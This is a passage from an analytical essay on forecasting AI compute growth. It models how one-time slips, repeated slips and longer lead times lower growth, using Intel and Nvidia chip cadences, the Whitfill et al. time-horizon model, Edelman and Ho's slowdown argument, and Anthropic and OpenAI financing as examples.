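| Late 2028 | Stargate New Mexico | 5.1 | 13–17 | 60–70% | 9–12 months |

Each time a new site sets a record from October 2027 to May 2028, it is six or seven months behind the trend line. This resembles a one-time delay of about six months, with growth continuing at close to its old rate. The gap is wider between openings, and just before Fairwater's new buildings open, the record would be 72% below the line. But the line was fitted to the dates when sites set records, so those are the fairest dates to compare.

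The wider gap in late 2028 is less reliable, because a site that companies begin in the next few months could open by then, and projections can't include unannounced projects. The earlier gaps are uncertain too. For sites that have not yet held the record, Epoch AI expects its capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.5 of the truth 80% of the time, and its dates to be within six months. An error of that size could remove most of the gap at any one site, or double it. Delays are more likely than early openings. After reviewing the known candidates in June, Epoch AI thought the record unlikely to grow faster than its trend through 2028, which it would have to do to make up a shortfall.

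Power capacity gives a partial check on the shortfall in computing capacity, because it doesn't depend on which chips a company installs. In September, Epoch AI compared upcoming sites with the trend in record power capacity, which has doubled every ten months. Colossus 2 and New Carlisle roughly followed the trend into early 2027. The three sites due to set records in 2028 had about half the power expected from the trend, putting them about ten months behind. One of them, Hyperion, has since moved to the end of 2028. The computing shortfall is therefore unlikely to come only from assumptions about chips. But because only six past records define the power trend, Epoch AI considered it unclear whether growth would slow.

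## How repeated slips lower the growth rate

If compute is growing fourfold a year, a one-time six-month slip immediately puts it 50% below the original trend, and the shortfall stays at 50%. If the annual growth factor instead falls from 4 to 3, the shortfall starts at zero and takes 2.4 years to reach 50%. It then keeps growing, reaching 76% after five years.

If the growth factor falls from g to g′, the shortfall after t years is:

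shortfall = 1 − (g′ ÷ g)ᵗ

| Years since the change | Shortfall after a six-month slip | Shortfall if growth falls from 4 to 3 | Equivalent delay if growth falls from 4 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 13% | 1.2 months |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 2.5 months |
| 2 | 50% | 44% | 5.0 months |
| 2.4 | 50% | 50% | 6.0 months |
| 3 | 50% | 58% | 7.5 months |
| 5 | 50% | 76% | 12.5 months |

A company that starts with 100 units of compute and expects fourfold annual growth plans to have 102,400 units in five years. With a single six-month slip it would have 51,200, and with threefold annual growth it would have 24,300.

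It is hard to tell a one-time delay from slower growth after only one year. If compute is 25% below trend by then, it may have slipped by 2.5 months, or it may now be growing threefold a year instead of fourfold. Four years later, the shortfall would still be 25% after a one-time delay but 76% if growth had slowed. A forecaster who chose the wrong explanation would be off by a factor of about three.

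### The delay to a milestone

Forecasters often want to know when compute will reach some level, such as 100 times today's. A single six-month slip delays every later milestone by six months, while a growth slowdown causes longer delays for more distant milestones.

Suppose compute would have reached the milestone in T years on the old trend, growing by a factor of gᵀ. At the new growth factor, it needs T × log g ÷ log g′ years to grow by the same amount. The delay is the difference:

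delay = T × (log g ÷ log g′ − 1)

If growth falls from fourfold to threefold a year, the part in brackets is 0.26, so each year of the original wait adds about three months of delay. At fourfold growth, compute reaches 100 times today's level in 3.3 years and 1,000 times in 5.0 years. At threefold growth, it reaches them about 0.9 and 1.3 years later.

| New growth factor | Delay to 10 times today's compute (due in 1.7 years) | Delay to 100 times (due in 3.3 years) | Delay to 1,000 times (due in 5.0 years) |
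|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2.5 | 10 months | 20 months | 31 months |
| 2 | 20 months | 40 months | 60 months |

A milestone is delayed by more than the equivalent delay on its due date. Five years after growth slows from fourfold to threefold a year, compute is at the level the old trend reached 12.5 months earlier. But a milestone due on that date arrives almost 16 months late, because compute has to grow the rest of the way at the slower rate.

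If the slowdown begins S years from now, only the part of the wait after that date gets longer, so T − S replaces T in the formula. If the slowdown starts in two years, the milestone at 100 times today's compute arrives four months late, and the one at 1,000 times arrives nine months late. Milestones reached within two years aren't delayed.

### How slips add up

Compute often grows in generations, as companies replace one kind of chip or cluster with the next. If each generation multiplies compute by k and arrives c years after the one before, the yearly growth factor is k^(1/c). If every generation then takes d years longer than planned, it becomes:

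growth factor = k^(1/(c + d))

For example, if compute quadruples with every generation and generations are a year apart, compute grows fourfold a year. If each generation takes three months longer, the gap between generations is 1.25 years and the annual growth factor falls to 4^(1/1.25), or about 3.0. With a slip of one month per generation it would be 3.6, and with six months it would be 2.5.

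A single slip delays the trend without permanently lowering its growth rate. If one generation takes 15 months and later ones take 12 again, growth returns to fourfold a year, and each later generation arrives three months later than it would have.

| Generation | Original date | Date after a single slip | Date with a slip in every generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 12 | Month 15 | Month 15 |
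| 2 | Month 24 | Month 27 | Month 30 |
| 3 | Month 36 | Month 39 | Month 45 |
| 4 | Month 48 | Month 51 | Month 60 |
| 5 | Month 60 | Month 63 | Month 75 |

The fifth generation, with about 1,000 times the original compute, is 15 months late if every generation slips. The milestone formula gives nearly the same delay because it in effect counts the slips on the way to the milestone.

News that a company's chips are "three months late again" can describe either a one-time delay or slower growth. If each generation is three months behind the original calendar, the delay isn't growing and the trend has only shifted. If the company sets a new date after every slip and then misses it by three months, the total delay grows each time. A forecaster needs the original dates, or the intervals between actual deliveries, to tell which is happening.

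The effect of a slip also depends on the cadence. A three-month slip in a yearly cadence lowers growth as much as a six-month slip in a two-year cadence, because both lengthen the cadence by 25%.

The formula assumes that everything in a generation is late. If only the time between chip generations becomes 25% longer, the factor of 1.49 from better chips shrinks, and total growth falls from fourfold to about 3.7-fold a year. If only the growth from spending slows by the same proportion, for instance because each round of construction takes longer, total growth falls to about 3.3-fold.

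Slips add up when each generation has to wait for the one before, perhaps because it needs the same engineers, factory or money. They can also add up because the same difficulty returns each time, or because projects take longer as they get bigger.

The growth rate depends on both how long each generation takes and how much it multiplies compute. If a generation takes 15 months but multiplies compute by 5.7, growth stays at fourfold a year. A generation that arrives on time but only triples compute lowers growth as much as a slip of about three months would.

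### Intel's lengthening cadence

The chipmaker Intel used to move to a new manufacturing process about every two years. Each new process fit more transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's computing, into the same area. Processes have names such as 22 nm and 14 nm (nanometers), and newer ones have smaller numbers.

Intel co-founder Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that transistor density would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years, as chief executive Brian Krzanich recounted in Intel's *Q2 FY2015 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2015). That change lowered the expected growth factor from 2 to 1.41 a year.

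In October 2013, Intel delayed its first 14 nm chip, Broadwell, by one quarter because of problems with yield (the share of chips that work), according to Electronics360's *Intel Delays 14-nm Broadwell, Posts Mixed Q3* (2013). This looked like a single slip, and TechPowerUp's *Intel Delays 14 nm "Broadwell" Chips to Q1-2014* (2013) predicted that it would not delay Skylake, the next chip on the same process.

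Skylake kept its 2015 place on the roadmap, but Broadwell slipped further. 14 nm chips did not launch until the fourth quarter of 2014. According to AnandTech, that was two and a half years after the launch of 22 nm.

| Process | Date on a two-year cadence from 22 nm | Intel's plan | Actual date | Time since the previous process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 nm | – | – | Q2 2012 | – |
| 14 nm | Q2 2014 | Early 2014 (as of October 2013) | Q4 2014 | 2.5 years |
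| 10 nm | Q2 2016 | Late 2016, later changed to second half of 2017 | 2019, in high volume | More than 4 years |

After 14 nm arrived late, an observer could reasonably have forecast 10 nm for late 2016, two years after 14 nm. Intel planned for that date too, hoping that the trouble with 14 nm was an exception. If the cadence had slowed permanently to two and a half years, the forecast would have been mid-2017. One long interval was not enough to show whether it had, but there was already some reason to doubt that the delay was an exception. Engadget's *Intel delays next-gen chips as Moore's law begins to crack* notes that Ivy Bridge, the first 22 nm chip, had also been behind schedule.

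In July 2015, Intel delayed its 10 nm process to the second half of 2017. Krzanich told investors that the last two transitions, to 22 nm and 14 nm, had each taken about two and a half years, and that Intel's cadence was now "closer to 2.5 years than two". He said Intel was still using an old generation of lithography, the technique that prints circuits onto silicon, so finer patterns took more and more steps. He expected this to slow 10 nm too.

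An observer had now seen two long intervals, a third was on the way, and the cause would probably return. Together, these were much stronger evidence of a slowdown than one missed date. If density doubles with each process, introducing a new process every two and a half years instead of every two lowers density's yearly growth factor from 1.41 to 1.32. Over ten years, density would grow 16-fold instead of 32-fold.

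Larger steps made up for some of the lost growth. Intel reported that Broadwell's transistor density was 2.2 times that of its 22 nm predecessor. A 2.2-fold gain over two and a half years is growth by a factor of 1.37 a year, so the larger step offset about half of the slowdown from the longer cadence.

Intel didn't regard the slowdown as permanent. Krzanich said the company would always try to get back to a two-year cycle, though its success would depend partly on a new kind of lithography that uses extreme ultraviolet light. AnandTech reported that Intel hoped to have the next process, 7 nm, in volume production in 2019, two years after 10 nm, but AnandTech considered this questionable.

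Even the longer cadence was too optimistic. Intel shipped a few 10 nm chips in 2018 and reached high volume only in 2019. Relative to a two-year cadence starting at 22 nm, 14 nm was six months late and 10 nm about three years late. An observer who concluded in 2015 that growth had slowed was right, but would still have expected 10 nm about two years too early if they assumed the new cadence would hold.

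Once a company plans around a slower cadence, its suppliers slow down too, which makes catching up harder. Intel's chief financial officer, Stacy Smith, said on the 2015 call that the company would buy some of its 10 nm equipment later than it would have on a two-year cadence. This was one of several reasons Intel cut its planned investment for that year.

Intel filled the extra year between new processes with a third 14 nm chip, Kaby Lake, so computer makers, who wanted new products every year, hardly noticed the gap. Yearly product releases are therefore weak evidence that the underlying technology is improving as fast as before.

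### Nvidia's yearly releases

Nvidia also releases new AI chips every year, and like Intel, it had a late generation. In May 2024, it planned to increase shipments of its Blackwell chips in the quarter ending that October. It then had to change the design to improve the yield, and volume shipments began the following quarter, when Blackwell brought in $11 billion. The slip was about three months, not counting later overheating problems during installation.

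Blackwell's delay did not push back its successor, Rubin. In June 2024, before Blackwell slipped, Nvidia scheduled Rubin for 2026, and in March 2025 it narrowed this to the second half of that year. In June 2026, server suppliers still expected shipments to rise from the third quarter (Lee, 2026, *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26*). Nvidia confirmed in November that it had shipped Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that combines 72 Rubin chips with its Vera processors.

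| Chip | Planned volume shipments | Actual date, or plan as of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | August–October 2024 | November 2024–January 2025 |
| Rubin | Second half of 2026 | August–October 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 | 2027 |
| Feynman | 2028 | 2028 |

This looks like a single slip that later generations made up for. But a slip of several months can go unnoticed when a plan gives only a year or half-year. The record is also very short, with just one late generation followed by one on time.

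Rubin generated $20 billion in its first quarter of volume shipments, almost twice as much as Blackwell did in its first (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Nvidia calls this the fastest launch in its history. But Rubin made up a smaller share of data center revenue at launch, about 19% compared with 31% for Blackwell.

Installation has also become faster. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that large cloud companies got Vera Rubin systems running in about a month, half the time they needed for Blackwell.

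Some Rubin systems are still likely to be late. Yang (2026) reports in *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%* that the bank Nomura expects shortages of memory and other parts to delay some deliveries from late 2026 to early 2027. Nomura cut its 2026 estimate for Rubin chips by 19%, from 2.02 million to 1.63 million. But its estimate for all of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which include Blackwell models, fell by only 3%, to 60,000. This suggests that Blackwell racks will fill some of the gap.

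Nomura raised its 2027 rack estimate from 66,000 to 75,000, which lifts its total for the two years from 128,000 to 135,000. If this is right, Nvidia will more than make up for the late batch within a year, and the cadence will not change.

The next generation is less certain. In July 2026, rumors spread that Kyber, a new rack design, would slip from 2027 to 2028. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) notes that then chief executive Jensen Huang did not address them. But according to *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026), Nvidia denied the delay, and Taiwanese suppliers did not expect it to change the chip roadmap. In November, Nvidia still planned to release Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028.

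If Kyber slips by a year but later generations keep to a yearly cadence, growth will return to its old rate. If Feynman then slipped to 2030, that would be more worrying, because the total delay would grow from one year to two.

Nvidia's yearly releases also include smaller updates. The first volume quarters of Blackwell and Rubin were 21 months apart, and Nvidia released an improved version of Blackwell, called Blackwell Ultra, between them. A forecaster estimating growth from the roadmap needs to know how much each release improves performance as well as when it arrives. If Nvidia kept its dates but made smaller improvements, growth would slow even without a slip.

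### From slower compute growth to later AI capabilities

Slower growth in compute could also delay improvements in AI capabilities. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate the size of this delay in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using a measure of AI ability called the time horizon. The research organization METR developed this measure and explains it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR gives AI agents software tasks, measures each task's length by the hours a human expert needs, and finds the length at which an agent succeeds with a given reliability. An agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% reliability should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

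The time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while compute also grew exponentially. Whitfill and colleagues connect the two trends in two steps:

- A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. Better algorithms therefore have the same effect as more compute.
- Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. Each improvement may make the next one harder to find, so steady progress requires more and more experiments.

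If γ is the strength of the first relationship and r is the strength of the second, the long-run results are:

growth of algorithms = r × growth of experimental compute

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithms)

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of total research compute. All the compute terms then grow at the same rate, which leaves:

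growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

The growth rate here is the slope on a logarithmic chart. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. At half the growth rate, a trend that grew fourfold a year would double every year instead of every six months.

With this relationship, the milestone formula for compute also works for task lengths, because γ and r stay the same after the slowdown and cancel out. If compute growth fell from fourfold to threefold a year, the time horizon would double every 8.8 months instead of every seven. A task length that AI would otherwise have reached in four years would take about one year longer.

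The forecast requires γ to stay constant as compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family have nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. If γ is constant, each family's time horizons should form a straight line when plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes, and the two lines should have the same slope.

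A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after an adjustment for models whose size did not match the amount of training data. With the adjustment, γ was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

The largest models did somewhat worse than a straight line predicts, and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, so Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive. The test covers only the first step of the model. It provides no evidence about whether algorithms would improve more slowly if companies had less compute for experiments, and about half of the predicted slowdown depends on that.

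Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's own 2025 projections of its compute spending up to 2030. In these projections, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and much more slowly afterward. They forecast that AI will then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after 2028, when compute grows more slowly. AI reaches 50% reliability on one-week tasks only two years late, since most of that progress happens while compute is still growing fast. Reaching 80% reliability on tasks of the same length is harder, so more of the progress happens during the slower period.

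The delays would be even longer if extra compute brought diminishing gains, as the results for the largest models might suggest. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

A fall from fourfold to threefold growth would cause much shorter delays than these. A slowdown that starts in about 2028 can move a milestone from 2029 to 2033 only if growth falls to less than half its earlier rate. The exact years therefore depend heavily on spending plans that OpenAI may have changed since.

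Newer measurements also show faster progress. METR (2026) estimates that the time horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period but every 131 days since 2023. If compute growth did not speed up by as much, the relationship between compute and the time horizon is less constant than the forecast requires.

With faster progress, AI would also reach more milestones before any slowdown begins. If the best models had reached a horizon of 16 hours by May 2026, they would reach one working month (about 167 hours) between mid-2027 and early 2028 at these two rates. A slowdown in 2028 would then hardly affect that milestone. However, METR may not be able to confirm this, because its current tasks do not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

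A more basic objection is that the main model leaves out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research. If AI systems could find better algorithms without more compute, progress might continue or even accelerate while compute growth slowed. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their forecast would fail in that case. They assume that compute for experiments, rather than the number of researchers, limits progress.

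They also tested a version in which research labor matters. Using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff was growing 1.6-fold a year, they found that halving compute growth would reduce the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. If hiring slowed along with compute because both depend on the same investment, the reduction would again be 50%.

This answers the objection only for human researchers, since AI research labor could grow much faster than 1.6-fold a year. If it grows with both compute and the quality of algorithms, better algorithms help to find more of them, and the outcome depends on the product of r and labor's share of the research input. The estimates for OpenAI are 0.95 and 0.67, which give a product of 0.64. If the product is below 1, each round of improvement adds less than the one before. Progress would be faster than with human researchers alone, but in the long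 run it would still slow in proportion to compute. If the product is above 1, progress could accelerate even if compute stopped growing. Both estimates come from a period when people did most of the research, so they are weak evidence about which case will apply.

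## How longer lead times slow reinvestment

Compute growth can slow even if nobody misses a deadline. A company with more compute can sell more AI services and attract more investment, then spend the money on more compute. Each round of this loop takes at least one lead time, which is the time between deciding to invest in compute and using it. Longer lead times therefore slow growth, much as repeated delays do by lengthening the time between increases in compute.

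### The reinvestment equation

Suppose each unit of compute pays for b new units a year, and these take L years to arrive. The compute arriving now then depends on how much the company had when it placed the orders:

new compute per year = b × compute L years earlier

If compute C grows steadily at a continuous rate r, it increases by r × C a year, and L years earlier it was C × e^(−rL). Here e is about 2.718, and r is the natural logarithm of the growth factor, so fourfold annual growth means an r of 1.386. Putting both expressions into the first equation and dividing by C gives:

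r = b × e^(−rL)

With fourfold growth a year and a lead time of six months, the company had half its present compute when it placed the orders arriving now. So b, which includes investors' money as well as revenue, must be 2 × 1.386, or 2.77.

If the lead time lengthens permanently to one year and b stays at 2.77, r falls to 1.01 and compute grows about 2.75-fold a year. At that rate, compute a year earlier was 36% of today's, and 36% of 2.77 is 1.01, which matches r.

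| Lead time | Growth factor (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.9 | 4.7 months |
| 6 months | 4.0 | 6.0 months |
| 9 months | 3.2 | 7.2 months |
| 12 months | 2.75 | 8.2 months |
| 18 months | 2.3 | 10.2 months |
| 24 months | 2.0 | 12.0 months |

Doubling the lead time from six months to a year lengthens the doubling time by only 37%. When growth is slower, the compute that paid for today's deliveries is a larger fraction of today's total, which partly offsets the longer wait.

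A drop in funding can slow growth more than a longer lead time does. If b halves while the lead time stays at six months, growth falls to 2.4-fold a year. Investors can cancel the effect of a longer lead time by committing more money for each unit of existing compute. With a one-year lead time, growth stays fourfold a year if b doubles to 5.5.

The equation leaves out the retirement of old chips and holds b constant, although prices, profits and investors' confidence all change.

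### An interruption and a longer lead time compared

The same equation shows the effect of a single interruption. The table starts with 100 units of compute, fourfold annual growth and a six-month lead time. In the second column of results, the company permanently loses six months of deliveries. In the third, those deliveries all arrive at the end of the six months. In the last, every order placed from the start date onward takes a year to arrive.

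| Years | No disruption | Deliveries lost | Deliveries late | Lead time of one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 400 | 239 | 339 | 200 |
| 1.5 | 800 | 473 | 712 | 400 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 945 | 1,418 | 677 |
| 2.5 | 3,200 | 1,890 | 2,835 | 1,077 |
| 3.5 | 12,800 | 7,560 | 11,340 | 3,008 |

After the lost deliveries, growth returns to fourfold a year and the shortfall settles at 41%, equivalent to a delay of 4.6 months. Moving the whole schedule by six months would have caused a 50% shortfall. The shortfall here is smaller because the company keeps earning from all 100 units during the interruption, so its next orders are larger.

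The late deliveries also cause a lasting shortfall of about 11%, because the delayed compute earned nothing for six months and later orders depend on earnings.

Only the longer lead time changes the growth rate. Compute first stops growing for a while, because the last orders placed under the old lead time have arrived and the first placed under the new one have not. For the next six months the shortfall is 50%, the same as after a one-time six-month slip. Compute then grows about 2.75-fold a year, and the shortfall widens to 76% by the end of the table.

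### Edelman and Ho's forecast of a slowdown

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that longer lead times would soon slow the growth of AI compute.

The first is about investors. Nobody knows how much a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, and it would cost at least a thousand times as much as today's clusters. Edelman and Ho therefore expect investors to scale up in smaller steps, perhaps tenfold each, and to see what each step earns before paying for the next. They cite the disbelief OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman faced in early 2024 when he tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure.

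Each increase in scale also takes longer than the last. A laboratory can rent a few thousand chips within days, but to get tens of thousands it has to buy them. For hundreds of thousands, it often needs a new data center. Beyond that, the world needs more chip factories (fabs).

| Main constraint | Laboratory's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
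| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The estimates come from a handful of projects and industry figures. Meta, for example, took six months to add 10,000 chips to a research cluster. Fab equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and installing it and reaching a high yield takes longer. The chipmaker TSMC expected construction of its Arizona fab to take about three years, and permits can add more time.

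Edelman and Ho conclude that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. Their table supports this, since a straight line through the midpoints rises by about 1.15 years per tenfold increase if rented chips are left out. But the slope depends heavily on the two ends of the table, and nobody had yet built a fab for a $300 billion AI investment.

The argument applies to a lab's total compute. Edelman and Ho thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because labs could give training a larger share of their chips.

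### Reconstructing the trillion-dollar date

Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. They expected a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 if that trend continued, or around 2035 with longer lead times.

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, which takes 5.3 years at 2.2-fold annual growth. Counting from mid-2025 gives late 2030, which matches the first date.

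For the second date, a 67-fold increase is 1.8 factors of ten, so adding one year for each factor gives a delay of only 1.8 years and a date in 2032. Edelman and Ho write that the delays accumulate, but they describe the adjustment only in words. They plausibly mean that each round of investment takes longer than the one before, because the company waits for results each time.

The following reconstruction uses that reading and assumes that the first round takes a year and multiplies the stock by 2.2. Later rounds also multiply it by 2.2, but each takes longer, by one year for every tenfold increase since the start.

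| Stock at start of round | Length of round | Stock at end of round | Date at end of round |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | 1.0 years | $33 billion | Mid-2026 |
| $33 billion | 1.3 years | $73 billion | Late 2027 |
| $73 billion | 1.7 years | $160 billion | Mid-2029 |
| $160 billion | 2.0 years | $351 billion | Mid-2031 |
| $351 billion | 2.4 years | $773 billion | Late 2033 |
| $773 billion | 0.9 years (part of a round) | $1 trillion | Late 2034 |

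The result is close to 2035, and growth falls from 2.2-fold to about 1.3-fold a year by the last round. The reconstruction also fits the essay's notes, where the 2.2-fold rate comes from the rise in OpenAI's yearly compute spending from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. But the notes don't give the length of a round, so the one-year length of the first round is a guess that happens to fit.

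The date depends heavily on that guess. If the first round takes two years and growth starts at the same rate, the date is mid-2032. If it takes six months, the date is late 2039, because more rounds are needed and each is longer than the last. Edelman and Ho's table puts the lead time at two to three years for a stock of $15 billion, which favors the earlier date.

The essay is also inconsistent about how fast lead times grow. Near the end, its main estimate is eight months for each tenfold increase, with four months as a plausible alternative. In the reconstruction, eight months gives mid-2033 and four months gives early 2032.

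About half of the delay in the 2035 forecast comes from cautious investors waiting for results, and the rest comes from construction times. Suppose companies instead keep placing new orders while earlier ones are still on the way, as in the reinvestment equation. With the same lead times (one year at first, plus another year for each tenfold increase), the stock reaches $1 trillion around the end of 2032. That is about two years later than on the original trend and two years earlier than if companies wait.

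So far, spending has grown faster than the forecast assumed. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said in testimony that compute would cost the company $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. With threefold growth from the same starting point, the reconstruction gives a date of late 2031, compared with early 2029 for the trend without longer lead times. The faster spending is only weak evidence against the mechanism, because the mechanism should have little effect in the first year or two.

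### Shorter builds and parallel work

xAI's Colossus 1 is the best-known counterexample to long lead times. xAI built the data center, which had over 100,000 chips, in 122 days. A project of that size would typically have taken one to two years. Edelman and Ho accept that money and political will can shorten lead times, and that developers can apply for permits before they have funding, but they doubt that this will be enough to prevent a slowdown.

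Later and larger sites have taken longer than Colossus 1, though less time than the forecast might suggest. Epoch AI finds that the largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. Colossus 2 now has about 15 times as much computing capacity as Colossus 1 had when it opened. If lead times grew by a year for every tenfold increase in capacity, a site that large should take about 14 months longer, or a year and a half compared with four months for Colossus 1. But the usual build time for a leading site has changed much less than that.

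These build times leave out the time a developer spends finding land, arranging power and raising money, which the lead time in the reinvestment equation includes. Epoch AI looks for the first land clearing in satellite images or permits, then for the first sign that a building is operating, and finally for the date when the site reaches one gigawatt. If there is no direct evidence of operation, it assumes that a building starts up 150 days after its roof is finished, provided that cooling and power are in place. Edelman and Ho put the full lead time at four to five years for Meta's Hyperion site, which was then due in late 2029 or 2030.

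The date of first operation can also mislead in the other direction, because large sites open in stages and start earning before they are complete. In the fourfold example, growth would fall to twofold if all new compute took two years to arrive. If half arrived after one year and half after two, growth would be about 2.3-fold.

Companies can also build several sites at once, so that more compute arrives after each lead time. Growth then need not slow if someone will pay for all the sites. However, Edelman and Ho note that developers may use the first buildings at a site to find problems before starting the next ones, and a chip shortage could still delay every site.

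A lab can avoid construction by renting existing compute. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic's quarterly compute spending reportedly doubled from about $3 billion to $6 billion between the first and second quarters. The deal gave Anthropic more compute with almost no lead time but did not add to the world's total, so renting can only postpone the need for new construction.

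### Paying for compute before the results arrive

The more serious challenge to Edelman and Ho is to their first premise, that investors wait for results. Anthropic is a good test case because it arranged a large buildout while its revenue was still small.

In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American infrastructure. Its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was then less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of which lenders committed before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026.

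About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom has agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5 billion, which also ranks behind the rest for repayment.

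Another $15.2 billion pays for data centers at five sites, and Google provides similar support. Lenders committed this money before construction began. The projects have different developers, so work can go ahead at all five sites at once.

Lenders release the money for the TPU loan in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. Each release depends on the delivery of equipment, which the lenders can claim if Anthropic defaults. The stages resemble the step-by-step investment that Edelman and Ho expected, but the lenders don't check after each one whether the previous chips made a profit.

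Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth at the leading laboratories, and the evidence supports this for Anthropic in early 2026. It is less clear that the same financing method will work at ten times the scale, because lenders relied partly on the credit of Broadcom and Google, which can absorb only limited losses. Broadcom and two investment firms plan to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, which will be a harder test.

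Anthropic's later commitments are much larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the company owed $900.9 billion under purchase contracts and leases, mostly for compute. Some of the contracts begin only between 2028 and 2031, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Anthropic has therefore committed to compute several years before it can know what that compute will earn.

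Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitment and can often reduce their use of its models with little or no notice. In June 2026, the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes this mismatch between the company's commitments and its customers'. Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. But it has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

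Waiting would have been risky too. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic was so short of compute that paying customers faced usage limits and outages. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a company with too little compute can lose customers to competitors, while one with too much may be unable to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its expectations, which means it thinks faster growth is about 90% likely. So Anthropic commits to compute before it sees results, but bases the amount on a cautious forecast.

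### OpenAI's compute and revenue

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), describes the company's growth as a reinvestment loop in which revenue pays for the next round of compute. She gives figures for three years.

| Year | Data center power | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
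| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | Over $20 billion | About $10.5 billion |

OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt has been steady, which supports the equation's assumption that each unit of compute brings in about the same revenue. But three rounded data points cannot show whether compute caused the revenue or rising demand caused OpenAI to obtain more compute. Friar believes more compute would have made revenue grow faster.

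Revenue alone could not have paid for this growth upfront. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If OpenAI had spent all its revenue on new sites, the revenue from each existing gigawatt would have paid for about 0.26 new gigawatts a year. With a one-year lead time, its power capacity would have grown 1.24-fold a year. Tripling every year required 3.3 new gigawatts a year for each existing gigawatt, more than 12 times as much.

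Other companies and investors made up the difference. OpenAI rents its data centers, so their owners pay upfront and recover the cost over several years. Even so, OpenAI's revenue covered only about 38% of its costs in 2025 ($13.07 billion of $34 billion), according to leaked accounts cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in from 2026 to 2030, according to a Financial Times report cited by Sacra.

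OpenAI's plans partly support Edelman and Ho's argument. Friar writes that the company commits capital "in tranches against real demand signals", which is close to the step-by-step approach they describe. But she also says that securing compute requires commitments years in advance. In January 2025, OpenAI set a goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. It passed that goal by April 2026, adding more than 3 gigawatts in the final 90 days, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Most of this capacity has yet to be built, but OpenAI did not wait for one large site to prove profitable before committing to the next.

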